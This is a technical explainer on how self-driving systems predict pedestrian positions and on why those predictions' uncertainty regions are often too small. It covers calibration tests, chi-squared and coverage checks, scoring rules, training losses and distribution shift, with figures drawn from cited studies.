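# Underestimated uncertainty in pedestrian prediction and its consequences for self-driving safety

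## How a self-driving car predicts where a pedestrian will be

Pedestrian trajectory prediction estimates where people on foot will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car needs this estimate because it cannot stop or swerve instantly, and at 50 km/h it travels almost 14 metres every second. Nobody can know a pedestrian's future position exactly, since a person at the kerb may wait or cross. Many systems therefore predict an area, called the prediction region, rather than a single point, and give the probability that the pedestrian will be inside it at a given moment. The planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, keeps the car away from this region.

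This method works only if the stated probability is right. Suppose the regions labeled 95% actually contain the pedestrian only 70% of the time. The planner will then accept paths whose calculated risk is within its limit but whose actual risk exceeds it, and it can't detect the error from its own calculations.

### From sensor data to braking and steering

*Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad) describes Autoware Mini, an open-source research system for autonomous driving that has run on a Lexus in the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The system is simple enough that we can trace how it handles one pedestrian, step by step.

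As a woman walks along the pavement towards a crossing, the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, returns a cloud of points, a few dozen of them from her. A neural network called the detector groups the points into objects and gives each a position, a shape and a class (pedestrian, vehicle or other). A tracker then matches the new detection to earlier ones, so the system records her as one person with a history rather than as a new object in every scan. The predictor takes her last eight positions, 0.4 seconds apart, and outputs candidate paths for the next 4.8 seconds. A rule-based planner then compares those paths with the car's own and directs the brakes and steering. The predictor runs every 0.4 seconds with new positions, while the rest of the system runs at least ten times a second.

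Each handover also loses information about uncertainty. The detector has a confidence score for the woman, and its estimate of her position may be off by some distance. If she walks close to another person, the tracker may have two detections that could each be her. The predictor usually receives only one pair of coordinates for each past moment, which it treats as exact. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) pass on the missing information by replacing each past position with a small spread of possible positions, whose width adds the detector's location error to the distance between rival detections. The same loss occurs with the maps that some cars draw from camera images as they drive. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* that errors in the kerbs and crossings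 of such a map carry over into the predicted paths, usually without any measure of the map's uncertainty.

### The forms a prediction takes

The simplest prediction is a single path. A constant-velocity model assumes that the pedestrian will keep moving at the same speed in the same direction. Zabolotnii and colleagues compared this model with four neural networks on four and a quarter hours of recordings from Tartu, with each method predicting one path over 4.8 seconds. The constant-velocity model missed the true position by 1.6 m on average, compared with 1.7 to 2.6 m for the networks. Its error reached 3 m by the end of the 4.8 seconds, but a single path does not show how large its error may be.

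Many networks instead generate a set of sampled paths, often twenty, as examples of what the person might do. Researchers commonly score only the sample closest to the path the person actually took, which makes the method look more accurate than it would be in use. One network in the Tartu comparison cut its average error from 1.87 m to 0.92 m when it was scored on the best of ten paths, but a car on the road can't tell which of the ten is best. Only some predictors attach a probability to each path. A large set also makes planning harder, because one stray sample that takes a pedestrian off the pavement and into the road may be enough to make the car brake.

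A third form gives a Gaussian for each future moment, a bell-shaped hill of probability over the ground that is highest at the most likely position. It is compact and yields a definite region, but a single hill represents a choice badly. If a person will either wait at the kerb or cross, the peak can land between the two outcomes, where almost nobody ends up. A mixture of Gaussians handles this with several hills, each with its own weight, such as 0.7 for waiting and 0.3 for crossing. *Reliable Probabilistic Human Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Applications* (Hetzel, Reichert and colleagues, 2024) presents a predictor of this type that is light enough to run on a low-power onboard computer.

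A worst-case reachable set contains every position a pedestrian could reach under assumed limits on speed and acceleration, without assigning probabilities to those positions. A pedestrian who stays within the limits can't be outside the set, so it could serve as a safeguard in case a probabilistic predictor is wrong. However, the set grows quickly. Someone who can run at 3 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 6 m of where they started after two seconds.

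### How a Gaussian becomes a region

A Gaussian over the ground has a mean, μ, which is its centre, and a covariance, Σ, which is a two-by-two matrix that gives the size, shape and direction of the spread. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances, the squares of the standard deviations along the two axes. The two off-diagonal entries are equal and measure how errors along one axis vary with errors along the other. If they are not zero, the spread is tilted relative to the axes.

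Whether one metre from the mean is a lot depends on the spread. The Mahalanobis distance d takes account of this by measuring distance from the predicted mean in units of the predicted spread. For a position x,

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

If true positions really do follow the predicted Gaussian, d² follows a known curve, the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, define their regions this way. In two dimensions the formula is short:

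probability that d² ≤ c = 1 − e^(−c/2).

For a 95% region, e^(−c/2) must equal 0.05, so c = −2 ln 0.05 = 5.99. The region then contains every position where d is at most √5.99, or 2.45.

A round Gaussian has the same standard deviation, s, in every direction. The Mahalanobis distance is then the ordinary distance from the mean divided by s, and the 95% region is a circle of radius 2.45s, or 1.22 m when s = 0.5 m. A circle of radius 1.96s, the familiar multiplier for a 95% interval in one dimension, holds only 85% of the probability. People are usually harder to predict along their direction of walking than across it, which makes the region an ellipse. With standard deviations of 0.8 m along and 0.3 m across, the 95% region reaches 1.96 m ahead of and behind the mean and 0.73 m to each side.

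Because a mixture has no single centre to measure from, Hetzel and colleagues draw many random positions from the predicted mixture and find what share of them lie where the probability density is at least as high as at a given point. If that share is 90% or less, the point belongs to the 90% region. This region can consist of two separate areas, one on the pavement and one in the road.

### Coverage, calibration and size

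Coverage is the share of cases in which the pedestrian's true position falls inside the prediction region. A case in which it falls outside is a miss. A predictor is calibrated if its coverage equals the stated probability at every level, so its 50% regions contain 50% of the true positions and its 90% regions contain 90%. It is overconfident if its regions are too small, which puts coverage below the stated probability, and underconfident if they are too large. Coverage and calibration can only be judged over many predictions. A single miss doesn't show that a predictor is overconfident, because even a calibrated predictor's 95% regions should exclude the true position in 5% of cases.

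Coverage falls quickly when the predicted spread is too small. If the predictor's s is half the true standard deviation, the circle of radius 2.45s reaches only 1.22 true standard deviations, and its coverage is 1 − e^(−5.99/8), or 53%. A planner that keeps the predicted probability of collision below a fixed limit (a chance constraint) would still treat the coverage as 95%.

Errors of this size occur in practice. Da Silva Martins and colleagues gave a predictor named VISTA the output of a real tracker on video of an Oxford street. When VISTA had been trained on hand-marked histories free of tracking errors, its 95% regions measured 0.84 m² and contained 25.6% of the true positions. They then trained it on histories with simulated tracking errors, using a second network trained on clean histories as a guide. The regions grew to 8.03 m² and coverage rose to 86.2%, so the predictor was still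 overconfident.

Coverage can improve without larger regions. For MART, another predictor run on the same video, the same change in training shrank the 95% regions from 10.8 to 8.79 m² and raised coverage from 83.3% to 97.5%. The smaller regions contained more of the pedestrians because MART's predicted paths had moved closer to the real ones.

Calibration alone is not enough. A predictor could use only a pedestrian's present position and draw a circle around it wide enough to hold 95% of all walkers 4.8 seconds later. The circle would have a radius of about 8 m and an area of about 200 m². Its coverage would match the stated 95%, but it would block the pavement and the road beside it, so the car could hardly pass anyone. Hetzel and colleagues therefore assess sharpness, meaning how tight the regions are, alongside reliability, their word for agreement between stated probability and coverage.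 A planner needs the smallest regions that still keep their stated coverage.

How far the uncertainty in a prediction can be reduced depends partly on people and partly on the model. Sun and colleagues make the usual distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise inherent in the observations, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited data. Ten people with identical histories at the same kerb will not all do the same thing, and more data would measure that spread better without reducing it. But if a model predicts poorly how people on crutches move because its training data included very few of them, more examples would help. The covariance in a Gaussian prediction normally reflects the spread the network found in its training data. Where those data were thin, the covariance is unreliable and can be small even for someone whose movement the model has no basis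 for predicting. Sun and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty for map elements by comparing two output branches of one network and treating disagreement between them as a sign of it.

### Systems that learn prediction and planning together

In the modular Tartu system, engineers build detection, prediction and planning as separate parts. Many systems of 2025 and 2026 are instead end-to-end, meaning that training adjusts the whole chain towards the final driving path. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and that a system trained this way can still have modules. Checking calibration depends on whether the system still produces something like a pedestrian region that engineers can inspect while the car drives. *Planning-Oriented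 End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates auxiliary signals that only help during training from interfaces that remain visible in use, and lists uncertainty estimates among the interfaces a designer may keep.

According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its model is trained end to end but still produces explicit representations of objects and predicts the behaviour of other road users, and a separate onboard layer verifies each path the model proposes. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows predictions for other agents as an output next to the driving actions. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) defends the design by arguing that pure end-to-end networks risk failures nobody can trace. None of these three sources gives coverage figures for the predictions. *MAPLE* (2026), a research model,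 is also trained end to end and outputs future paths for the agents around the car.

Other designs output only the car's own motion. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a model that writes out a chain of reasoning and then generates a path for the car. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes that model's inputs and outputs, which include no region for a pedestrian. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes the systems of Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents a planner that generates 128 candidate paths for the car and estimates uncertainty from their spread. This uncertainty is about what the car should do, so it cannot be checked against where a pedestrian went. When a system outputs no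 region for a pedestrian, outsiders can count its collisions and near misses but cannot measure its coverage.

### The ETH and UCY recordings

Much research on pedestrian prediction uses two small video datasets, ETH and UCY. The survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019) lists 25 minutes and 650 pedestrian tracks for ETH, and 16.5 minutes and over 700 tracks for UCY. Both show people from above. The UCY scenes range from a sparsely populated shopping street to a crowd of students. According to *A Survey on Human-aware Robot Navigation* (2021), the ETH video was filmed at 25 frames a second, and positions were marked by hand at 2.5 frames a second. The standard test uses the same 2.5 frames a second. A predictor observes each person for 3.2 seconds (eight positions) and predicts the next 4.8 seconds (twelve positions).

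Street traffic differs from the ETH and UCY datasets in ways that matter for the size of the predicted regions. ETH and UCY contain only pedestrian tracks, so a predictor cannot learn from them how people behave in front of a car. Their fixed, raised cameras and hand-marked positions also give far cleaner histories than a moving vehicle gets. *Snapshot* (2024) contrasts them with datasets recorded from vehicles, such as nuScenes and Waymo Open Motion, which include hidden pedestrians, lost tracks and detection errors. The constant-velocity model had an average error of 1.6 m in Tartu, while Zabolotnii and colleagues list its average error on ETH and UCY as 0.52 m. The gap is wide, although the two numbers are not strictly comparable because the Tartu figure averages over a fresh prediction at every update.

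Hetzel and colleagues also object to the 3.2 seconds of observation. A car has no such record of a child who steps out from behind a parked van, and at 50 km/h it would travel 44 m while collecting one.

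## How to tell whether a predicted region is too small

The right size for a prediction region depends on how far real pedestrians stray from the prediction, so engineers can't judge it from the region alone. They need recordings of people whose movements weren't used to train the predictor, so that they can run it on the first part of each recording and compare the predicted regions with where each person went.

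### Counting misses

The most direct check is to count how many pedestrians end up outside the predicted region, separately for each stated level and each moment ahead. With 1,000 pedestrians, the 95% regions for one second ahead should miss about 50, and so should those for four seconds ahead. Hetzel and colleagues do this for 99 levels, from 1% to 99%, at every predicted moment, and plot observed coverage against the stated level. A calibrated predictor's plot follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one's falls below it. They also compute two scores. Average reliability is 1 minus the average gap between stated and observed coverage, and minimum reliability is 1 minus the largest gap. They call a predictor thoroughly reliable if these scores reach 0.95 and 0.90, respectively.

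The scores don't distinguish between gaps of the same size at different levels, although their consequences differ. A ten-point shortfall at the 50% level raises the miss rate from 50% to 60%. At the 99% level, it raises the miss rate from 1% to 11%, yet a predictor with that shortfall could still have a minimum reliability of 0.90. The scores also leave out the sign of the gap, so only the plot shows whether the regions are too small or too large.

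### What the coverage says about the spread

Take a round Gaussian with a stated standard deviation s, and suppose that real errors are k times as spread out, with a standard deviation of ks. The region with stated level p is a circle whose radius r satisfies r² = −2s² ln(1 − p). The share of true positions inside a circle of that radius is 1 − e^(−r²/(2k²s²)). Substituting the first expression into the second gives

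real coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/k²).

The same formula holds for an ellipse if both of its axes are wrong by the factor k.

| Real errors as a multiple of the stated spread (k) | Real coverage of a 95% region | Real coverage of a 99% region | Real coverage of a 99.9% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1.25 | 85% | 95% | 98.8% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 87% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 68% | 82% |
| 3 | 28% | 40% | 54% |

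When a predicted region is too small, its actual miss rate exceeds the stated rate by a larger factor at higher stated levels. With k = 2, a 95% region misses about nine times as often as stated, and a 99.9% region almost 180 times as often. Requesting a slightly higher level does not help much. To actually cover 95% of cases when k = 2, the planner would have to request a 99.9994% region.

The formula can also be solved for k. If regions with stated level p have a measured coverage c, then k = √(ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − c)), so a 95% region that covers 75% of outcomes suggests k is about 1.5. If the errors are Gaussian, estimates from different levels should agree. If the 50% regions suggest a k near 1 and the 99% regions suggest 2, the errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Most people walk on as expected, but a few end up much farther away than the predicted spread allows. A check at the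 50% level would miss this, so engineers need to test the level that the planner uses.

### Comparing distances with the chi-squared curve

A count of misses doesn't show how far outside the region each person was, but the squared Mahalanobis distance, d², does. If a Gaussian predictor is calibrated, d² should follow a chi-squared distribution in which half the values are below 1.39, 5% are above 5.99, and the mean is 2. If real errors are k times as large as the predicted spread implies, every d² is k² times as large, so k = 2 gives a mean of 8.

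In state estimation, the field that works out where a vehicle or robot is from noisy sensors, this is called the NEES (normalised estimation error squared) test. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, draw a histogram of d² for pedestrian predictions next to the chi-squared curve. A histogram shifted right of the curve means the predictor is overconfident, and one shifted left means it is underconfident.

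The usual numerical version compares the average d² with two limits. For 100 independent pedestrians, a calibrated predictor's average should fall between 1.63 and 2.41 in 95% of tests, and a higher average is a sign of overconfidence. *CoCo-InEKF* (2026), which presents a state estimator tested on simulated dance motions, instead gives the share of individual time steps whose d² falls within 95% limits. For a position on the ground, those limits would be 0.05 and 7.38.

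An average d² of 2 does not prove that the predictor is calibrated. In *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization*, Chen, Biggie and colleagues (2023) simulated a moving particle and tracked it twice, once with the correct noise settings and once with clearly wrong ones. They used a related statistic that compares predictions with measurements instead of true positions, and it averaged 2 both times. Only the scatter around the average differed, so they test the statistic's variance as well as its mean. The same can happen with pedestrians. Suppose the real spread of errors is 1.32 times the stated spread for half of the pedestrians and 0.5 times for the other half. The average d² is still about 2, but the 95% regions contain only 82% of the true positions in the first half.

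A high average d² can have more than one cause. If a predictor with s = 0.5 m always places people half a metre behind where they end up, its average d² is 3 even though the spread around that shifted point is correct. The radio-based drone tracker in *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) had an average of 23.29 where 4 was expected, so its covariance was about six times too small. The causes were correlations between axes, which the model left out, and occasional large errors in direction, and no single setting for the measurement noise could correct both.

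A low average Mahalanobis distance does not by itself show that a predictor is good, because a predictor can get one by predicting a huge variance. Mohamed, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Social-Implicit*, proposed ranking pedestrian predictors by this average, with lower values counting as better. They noted this problem and so paired the average with a measure of the spread's size.

### The delta empirical sigma value

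Researchers on pedestrian prediction often compare observed and ideal coverage only at one, two and three standard deviations. The observed coverage minus the ideal coverage is called the delta empirical sigma value, or ΔESV, and a negative value means that the predictor is overconfident. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, the ideal coverage at i standard deviations is 1 − e^(−i²/2), which gives 0.39, 0.86 and 0.99. The familiar 0.68, 0.95 and 0.997 are the one-dimensional values. If the true standard deviation is twice the predicted one (k = 2), the three ΔESVs are −0.28, −0.47 and −0.31.

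The measure grew out of *CovarianceNet* (Postnikov, Gamayunov and Ferrer, 2021), which reports the share of errors inside the one- and three-standard-deviation ellipses. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports ΔESV separately for each future time step.

The three values can have different signs. One network that Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tested scored +0.04 at one standard deviation and −0.17 at three, so slightly more people than predicted were close to the mean and far more than predicted were outside the largest ellipse. The value at three standard deviations matters more for a planner that must keep risk small. It can rise only to +0.01 when a predictor is underconfident but can fall to −0.99 when it is overconfident.

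### Why displacement errors cannot reveal a small region

According to Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues, researchers often choose between predictors by displacement error alone. The average displacement error (ADE) is the average distance between the predicted and true positions over all predicted moments, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last moment. When the prediction is a Gaussian, both are calculated from its mean, without using the covariance. Halving every standard deviation of a calibrated predictor would therefore reduce coverage of its 95% regions to 53% without changing ADE or FDE. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues trained one network in three ways and got an ADE of 0.42 m on the ZARA street scenes each time, but the average gap between ideal and observed coverage ranged from 5 to 36 percentage points.

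Scoring a predictor by the squared error averaged over all its sampled paths rewards overconfidence, as Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*. Their experiments concern drivers who follow another car, but the proof applies to any model that generates random paths. The expected squared error is the sum of the squared distance between the predicted and true means, the predicted variance, and the true variance. A predictor can therefore lower its error by shrinking its spread, and one with the right mean and no spread gets the best score.

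Best-of-N scoring counts only the sample closest to the true path. With N = 1, it equals the average error and rewards zero spread, while with many samples it rewards too much spread. Thiede and Brahma (2019) prove in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* that, for large N, the distribution with the best expected score is approximately the square root of the true probability density, rescaled to integrate to 1. If the true distribution is Gaussian, this multiplies the standard deviation by √2, so a predicted 95% region would contain the true position 99.75% of the time. Because the spread it rewards depends on N, the score is not a reliable measure of calibration.

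As *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) points out, a model can also lower its best-of-N error just by producing more samples.

Vehicle benchmarks also report a "miss rate". *LANet* (2025) defines a miss as a case in which none of the predicted paths comes within 2.0 m of the true endpoint, so the rate doesn't measure how often a pedestrian ends up outside a prediction region. A predictor whose 95% regions are 0.3 m in radius could be wrong by 1.5 m every time and still have a miss rate of zero. *SHARP* (2026) describes another benchmark score, which adds a penalty of (1 − p)² to the final error, where p is the probability given to the closest path. This score tests the probabilities given to the paths but not the size of any region around them.

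### Log loss and the Brier score

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. Zhou and colleagues recommend strictly proper rules. Under these rules, only the true probabilities get the lowest average penalty over many outcomes, so a predictor can't improve its expected score by misstating its uncertainty.

Two such rules suit collision risk. Let P be the predicted probability of a collision at one time step, and let C be 1 if a collision happens and 0 otherwise.

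Brier score = average of (P − C)²

Log loss = average of −[C ln P + (1 − C) ln(1 − P)]

The two differ sharply when a collision happens that the planner had almost ruled out.

| Predicted risk before a collision | Brier penalty | Log-loss penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.2 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

Suppose collisions happen in 1% of time steps. A planner that always estimates the risk at 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0099, and one that always estimates it at 0.01% gets 0.0100. Their log losses differ much more, at 0.056 and 0.092. Serfling and colleagues used both scores to grade a planner's collision risk estimates in simulation.

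Log loss also works for positions, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the predicted density at the place the person reached. For a round Gaussian with the right mean, a stated spread that is wrong adds k² − 1 − 2 ln k to the average penalty, where k is the real spread divided by the stated one. The added penalty is 1.61 if the stated spread is half the real one and 0.64 if it is double. For predictors that output only samples, Zhou and colleagues recommend the energy score, which is the average distance from the samples to the true position minus half the average distance between pairs of samples. Subtracting the second term removes the incentive to shrink the spread.

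None of these scores can replace a coverage check, because each combines accuracy and calibration in a single number. An accurate but overconfident predictor can therefore score better than a calibrated but vague one. On the ETH and UCY recordings, Ivanovic and colleagues found that the network with the best log loss and FDE was also the most overconfident.

### Good averages over the wrong people

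Averages over pedestrians can mislead because most people in a recording are walking along a pavement and will never come near the car. Similarly, in an example adapted from *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated over the year but wrong for each season.

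A predictor might be tested on 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 950 are walking steadily along the pavement and 50 are standing at the kerb, facing the road. If its 95% regions contain 931 of the first group and 20 of the second, pooled coverage is 95.1%, very close to the target, but coverage is 98% on the pavement and only 40% at the kerb. A car using this predictor could keep slightly too far from the pedestrians on the pavement and pass much too close to those at the kerb.

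Pooling results over time can also hide regions that are the wrong size. Postnikov and colleagues tested a network whose one-standard-deviation ellipses held 50% of errors on average, not far from the ideal 39%. But the network was underconfident at the start of the predicted period and overconfident at the end.

Testers should calculate coverage separately for people near the car's planned path, for children, and for people who seem about to cross. They should define these groups using only information available to the car when it made the prediction, such as a person's position, age or the direction they face. If testers instead pick out everyone who stepped into the road, they select people partly because they did something unlikely, and even a calibrated predictor's 95% regions will contain fewer than 95% of them. Coverage among people who crossed is still useful because it shows how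 often they were outside the predicted region, but it can't be compared directly with the stated level.

### How many pedestrians a claim needs

Suppose a predictor's regions produce no misses in n independent cases. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 cases without a miss support the claim "at most 1% misses" at 95% confidence. Claiming "at most 0.1%" requires 2,995 cases without a miss. If there is one miss, the 1% claim requires 473 cases. A predictor that misses exactly 1% of the time would pass the 299-case test only once in twenty attempts, so a predictor's true miss rate has to be considerably lower than the claimed limit for it to have a good chance of passing.

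Detecting a badly overconfident predictor takes far fewer cases. With 20 independent pedestrians, a calibrated predictor's 95% regions should miss one on average, and would miss four or more in fewer than 2% of such tests. If k = 2, about nine misses are likely.

The cases must be independent, so successive frames of one pedestrian can't be counted separately. A predictor that runs every 0.4 seconds makes 50 predictions for someone who is in view for 20 seconds, so 299 predictions could come from six people. If one of them turns round unexpectedly, a run of predictions will miss. Filter engineers have the same problem, and *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) sets its chi-squared limits by the number of separate simulation runs, not the number of time steps. For pedestrians, the safe approach is to count one prediction per person at each level and moment.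 Even that can overstate the evidence, because couples and groups move together.

Ivanovic and colleagues count 1,536 different pedestrians in the ETH and UCY datasets combined. That is too few to support a claim that a predictor misses at most 0.1% of pedestrians, even if it missed none of them. Each subgroup also needs a large enough sample of its own. If one pedestrian in twenty is standing at the kerb facing the road, testers need about 5,980 pedestrians to find the 299 required for a 1% claim about that group.

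## Why predicted regions come out too small

A predictor is overconfident when its errors are typically larger than its predicted spread, as when it is off by 20 cm but predicts a spread of 10 cm. A predictor that is typically wrong by 2 m is still calibrated if its predicted spread matches its errors, though it is not very useful. Anything that increases the errors therefore makes the regions too small only if the predicted spread does not grow with them.

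### How training sets the covariance

Most Gaussian predictors learn their covariance by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which is the log loss for positions used as a training target. For one true position it is

loss = ½ ln(det Σ) + ½ d² + a constant,

where d is the Mahalanobis distance and det Σ, the determinant of the covariance, grows with the area of the region. The two terms pull in opposite directions. Shrinking the region lowers the first term but raises the second, because the same error in metres then counts as more units of spread.

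For a round Gaussian with standard deviation s and an error of r metres, the loss is 2 ln s + r²/(2s²), leaving out the constant. If r is 0.5 m, the loss is 7.9 at s = 0.1 m, −1.1 at s = 0.35 m and 0.1 at s = 1 m. The loss is lowest when s² = r²/2. When the network can't distinguish between many pedestrians, the best s² is half their average squared error, which is the correct variance.

This balance depends on the errors during training, and a large network can make those errors unrealistically small by memorising its examples (overfitting). Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) describe the effect on the variance in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*. In one dimension, the slope of the loss with respect to the variance σ² is (σ² − r²)/(2σ⁴), where r is the error. Once r reaches zero, the slope is 1/(2σ²), which is always positive, so each training step reduces the variance, and the slope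 gets steeper as the variance shrinks. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) describes the end point as a loss that contains infinity minus infinity.

Even partial memorising can make a network's predicted regions too small. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 m on its training examples and 0.5 m on new people. It will predict a standard deviation of 0.25 m for both, and its 95% regions will contain only 53% of the new people.

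### Is the loss itself at fault?

*f-Cal* (2021), a paper on robot perception, reports that networks trained with this loss are typically poorly calibrated. Researchers disagree about why. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues blame the loss itself. They argue that a network can reduce it more easily by improving the mean than by learning a meaningful covariance. They also argue that training pushes d² towards zero because d² appears in the loss, whereas a calibrated predictor's d² values should follow the chi-squared distribution.

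The second argument leaves out the effect of the first term. If every covariance is multiplied by c, the average loss becomes ln c + (average d²)/(2c) plus a constant, which is lowest when c is half the average d². Training a network that can freely scale its covariances therefore brings the average d² on the training data to 2, the correct value. More generally, the true distribution minimises the expected loss. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, an overconfident predictor could always lower its loss by widening its regions.

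Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* that gradient-based training may never reach the true mean and variance, even though these minimise the loss. The training signal for the mean is the error divided by the variance, so the same error gets a hundredth of the weight when the predicted standard deviation is 1 m instead of 0.1 m. Cases that the network predicts badly early in training get a large variance and therefore little weight, so they stay badly predicted. In their demonstration, a network trained this way still hadn't fitted a simple sine wave after ten million updates, while training with ordinary squared error produced the best fit in a hundred thousand.

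Jordahn and colleagues did not find this problem. They trained networks to predict molecular properties, people's ages from photographs, house prices and the release years of songs. Several existing methods, including the plain loss, performed well when they trained until the predicted mean stopped improving and then corrected the variances with a single scaling factor fitted on held-out data. Without that correction, the variances were often close to zero, although they usually still ranked the predictions correctly from most to least certain.

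Limited data is a more likely cause of regions that are too small than a fault in the loss. The loss failure that Seitzer and colleagues describe gives badly predicted cases a large predicted variance, which makes their regions wide. In experiments by Jordahn and colleagues, variances fell close to zero because the network had memorised its training data, and using data it had not memorised restored their scale. Neither group tested pedestrian prediction, but the ETH and UCY recordings contain few people, and Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues attribute their large errors on the ETH scene to overfitting.

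### Training against the chi-squared curve

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues replaced the log loss with one that directly penalises poor calibration. At each predicted moment, their method calculates d² for all the pedestrians and estimates what share of the values lies below each of a series of thresholds. The loss is the average absolute difference between these shares and the chi-squared curve. To estimate the shares, the method replaces each d² with a narrow bell curve and adds the curves up, because a simple count changes in jumps and gives training no slope to follow. A second term penalises the distance between the predicted mean and the true position, because a predictor could otherwise match the chi-squared curve with poor means, as long as its spreads were accurate.

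They tested the loss on Social-LSTM, a network that processes each person's past positions in order and shares information between neighbours. When it was trained on the ordinary log loss, its ΔESVs, averaged over four scenes, were +0.147, −0.077 and −0.098 at one, two and three standard deviations. The table gives these values as coverage and includes a version trained on the log loss plus a penalty on the Mahalanobis distance.

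| Training of Social-LSTM | Coverage at 1 standard deviation | At 2 | At 3 | Mean absolute gap over 100 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 39% | 86% | 99% | 0 |
| Log loss | 54% | 78% | 89% | 0.120 |
| Log loss with Mahalanobis penalty | 74% | 92% | 96% | 0.248 |
| Chi-squared matching | 48% | 83% | 94% | 0.070 |

With the log loss, Social-LSTM's regions are too wide in the centre and too narrow in the tail. About 11% of positions fall outside a region that should contain 99% of them. The mean absolute gap doesn't show whether regions are too wide or too narrow. The version with the Mahalanobis penalty has the worst score of the three on this measure, but only 4% of positions fall outside its largest region, compared with 6% for chi-squared matching. A planner that uses only the largest region would therefore be safer with the worst-scoring version, although the predicted means would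 be less accurate.

A mixture of predictable and unpredictable people can produce this pattern without overfitting. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 m for 90% of pedestrians and 1 m for the other 10%, and the network can't tell the two groups apart. The single Gaussian that minimises the log loss has a standard deviation of 0.43 m. Its regions at one, two and three standard deviations contain 58%, 91% and 96% of positions. Social-LSTM's results on the UNIV scene, a crowd of students, were close to this at 55%, 88% and 97%. On the ETH and HOTEL scenes, however, even the regions at two standard deviations were much too small, containing only 67% and 72% of positions, so unpredictable individuals are unlikely to be the whole explanation there.

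The new loss improved calibration for most combinations of network and scene, and in many of them a simulated robot using the predictions also completed more runs. These results do not settle the dispute over the log loss, because Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tuned the training settings for their own loss but kept the originally published settings for the log loss. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the tuning. Accuracy also sometimes got worse. For DSTIGCN, a more recent network that represents pedestrians and their interactions as a graph, the mean absolute gap fell from 0.109 to 0.056, but the ADE rose from 0.56 m to 1.11 m, mostly because of the small ETH scene.

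The matching loss pools all pedestrians at a given moment, so it can also leave the regions too wide for some groups and too narrow for others.

### Scenes the network has not seen

Distribution shift can make a predicted covariance wrong even if training went well. The network learns how large errors tend to be for the histories and places in its training data, and nothing forces its predicted spread to grow when the inputs differ from those. A network trained on students crossing a campus might predict the same narrow spread for people running for a tram.

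Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues measured the effect by training one version of the DSTIGCN network on data from the same scene as the test data, and another on data from all the scenes except that one.

| Test scene | ADE, same scene | ADE, scene left out | Mean absolute gap, same scene | Mean absolute gap, scene left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 1.14 m | 0.93 m | 0.157 | 0.274 |
| HOTEL | 0.23 m | 0.56 m | 0.073 | 0.150 |
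| ZARA | 0.32 m | 0.36 m | 0.089 | 0.103 |
| UNIV | 0.53 m | 0.62 m | 0.111 | 0.255 |
| Average | 0.56 m | 0.62 m | 0.109 | 0.196 |

On average, the calibration error rose by 80% and the ADE by only 11%. On ETH, the predictions became more accurate, probably because the other scenes supplied more training data, but calibration got much worse.

The gap does not show whether regions are too small or too large, so these figures do not prove that the regions became smaller relative to the errors. Overconfidence is the more likely explanation, because DSTIGCN was already overconfident on familiar scenes, where 23% of positions fell outside its three-standard-deviation regions. Chi-squared matching reduced the average gap on left-out scenes from 0.196 to 0.152 but increased it on ZARA from 0.103 to 0.144, so calibration learned in one set of places carries over only partly to another.

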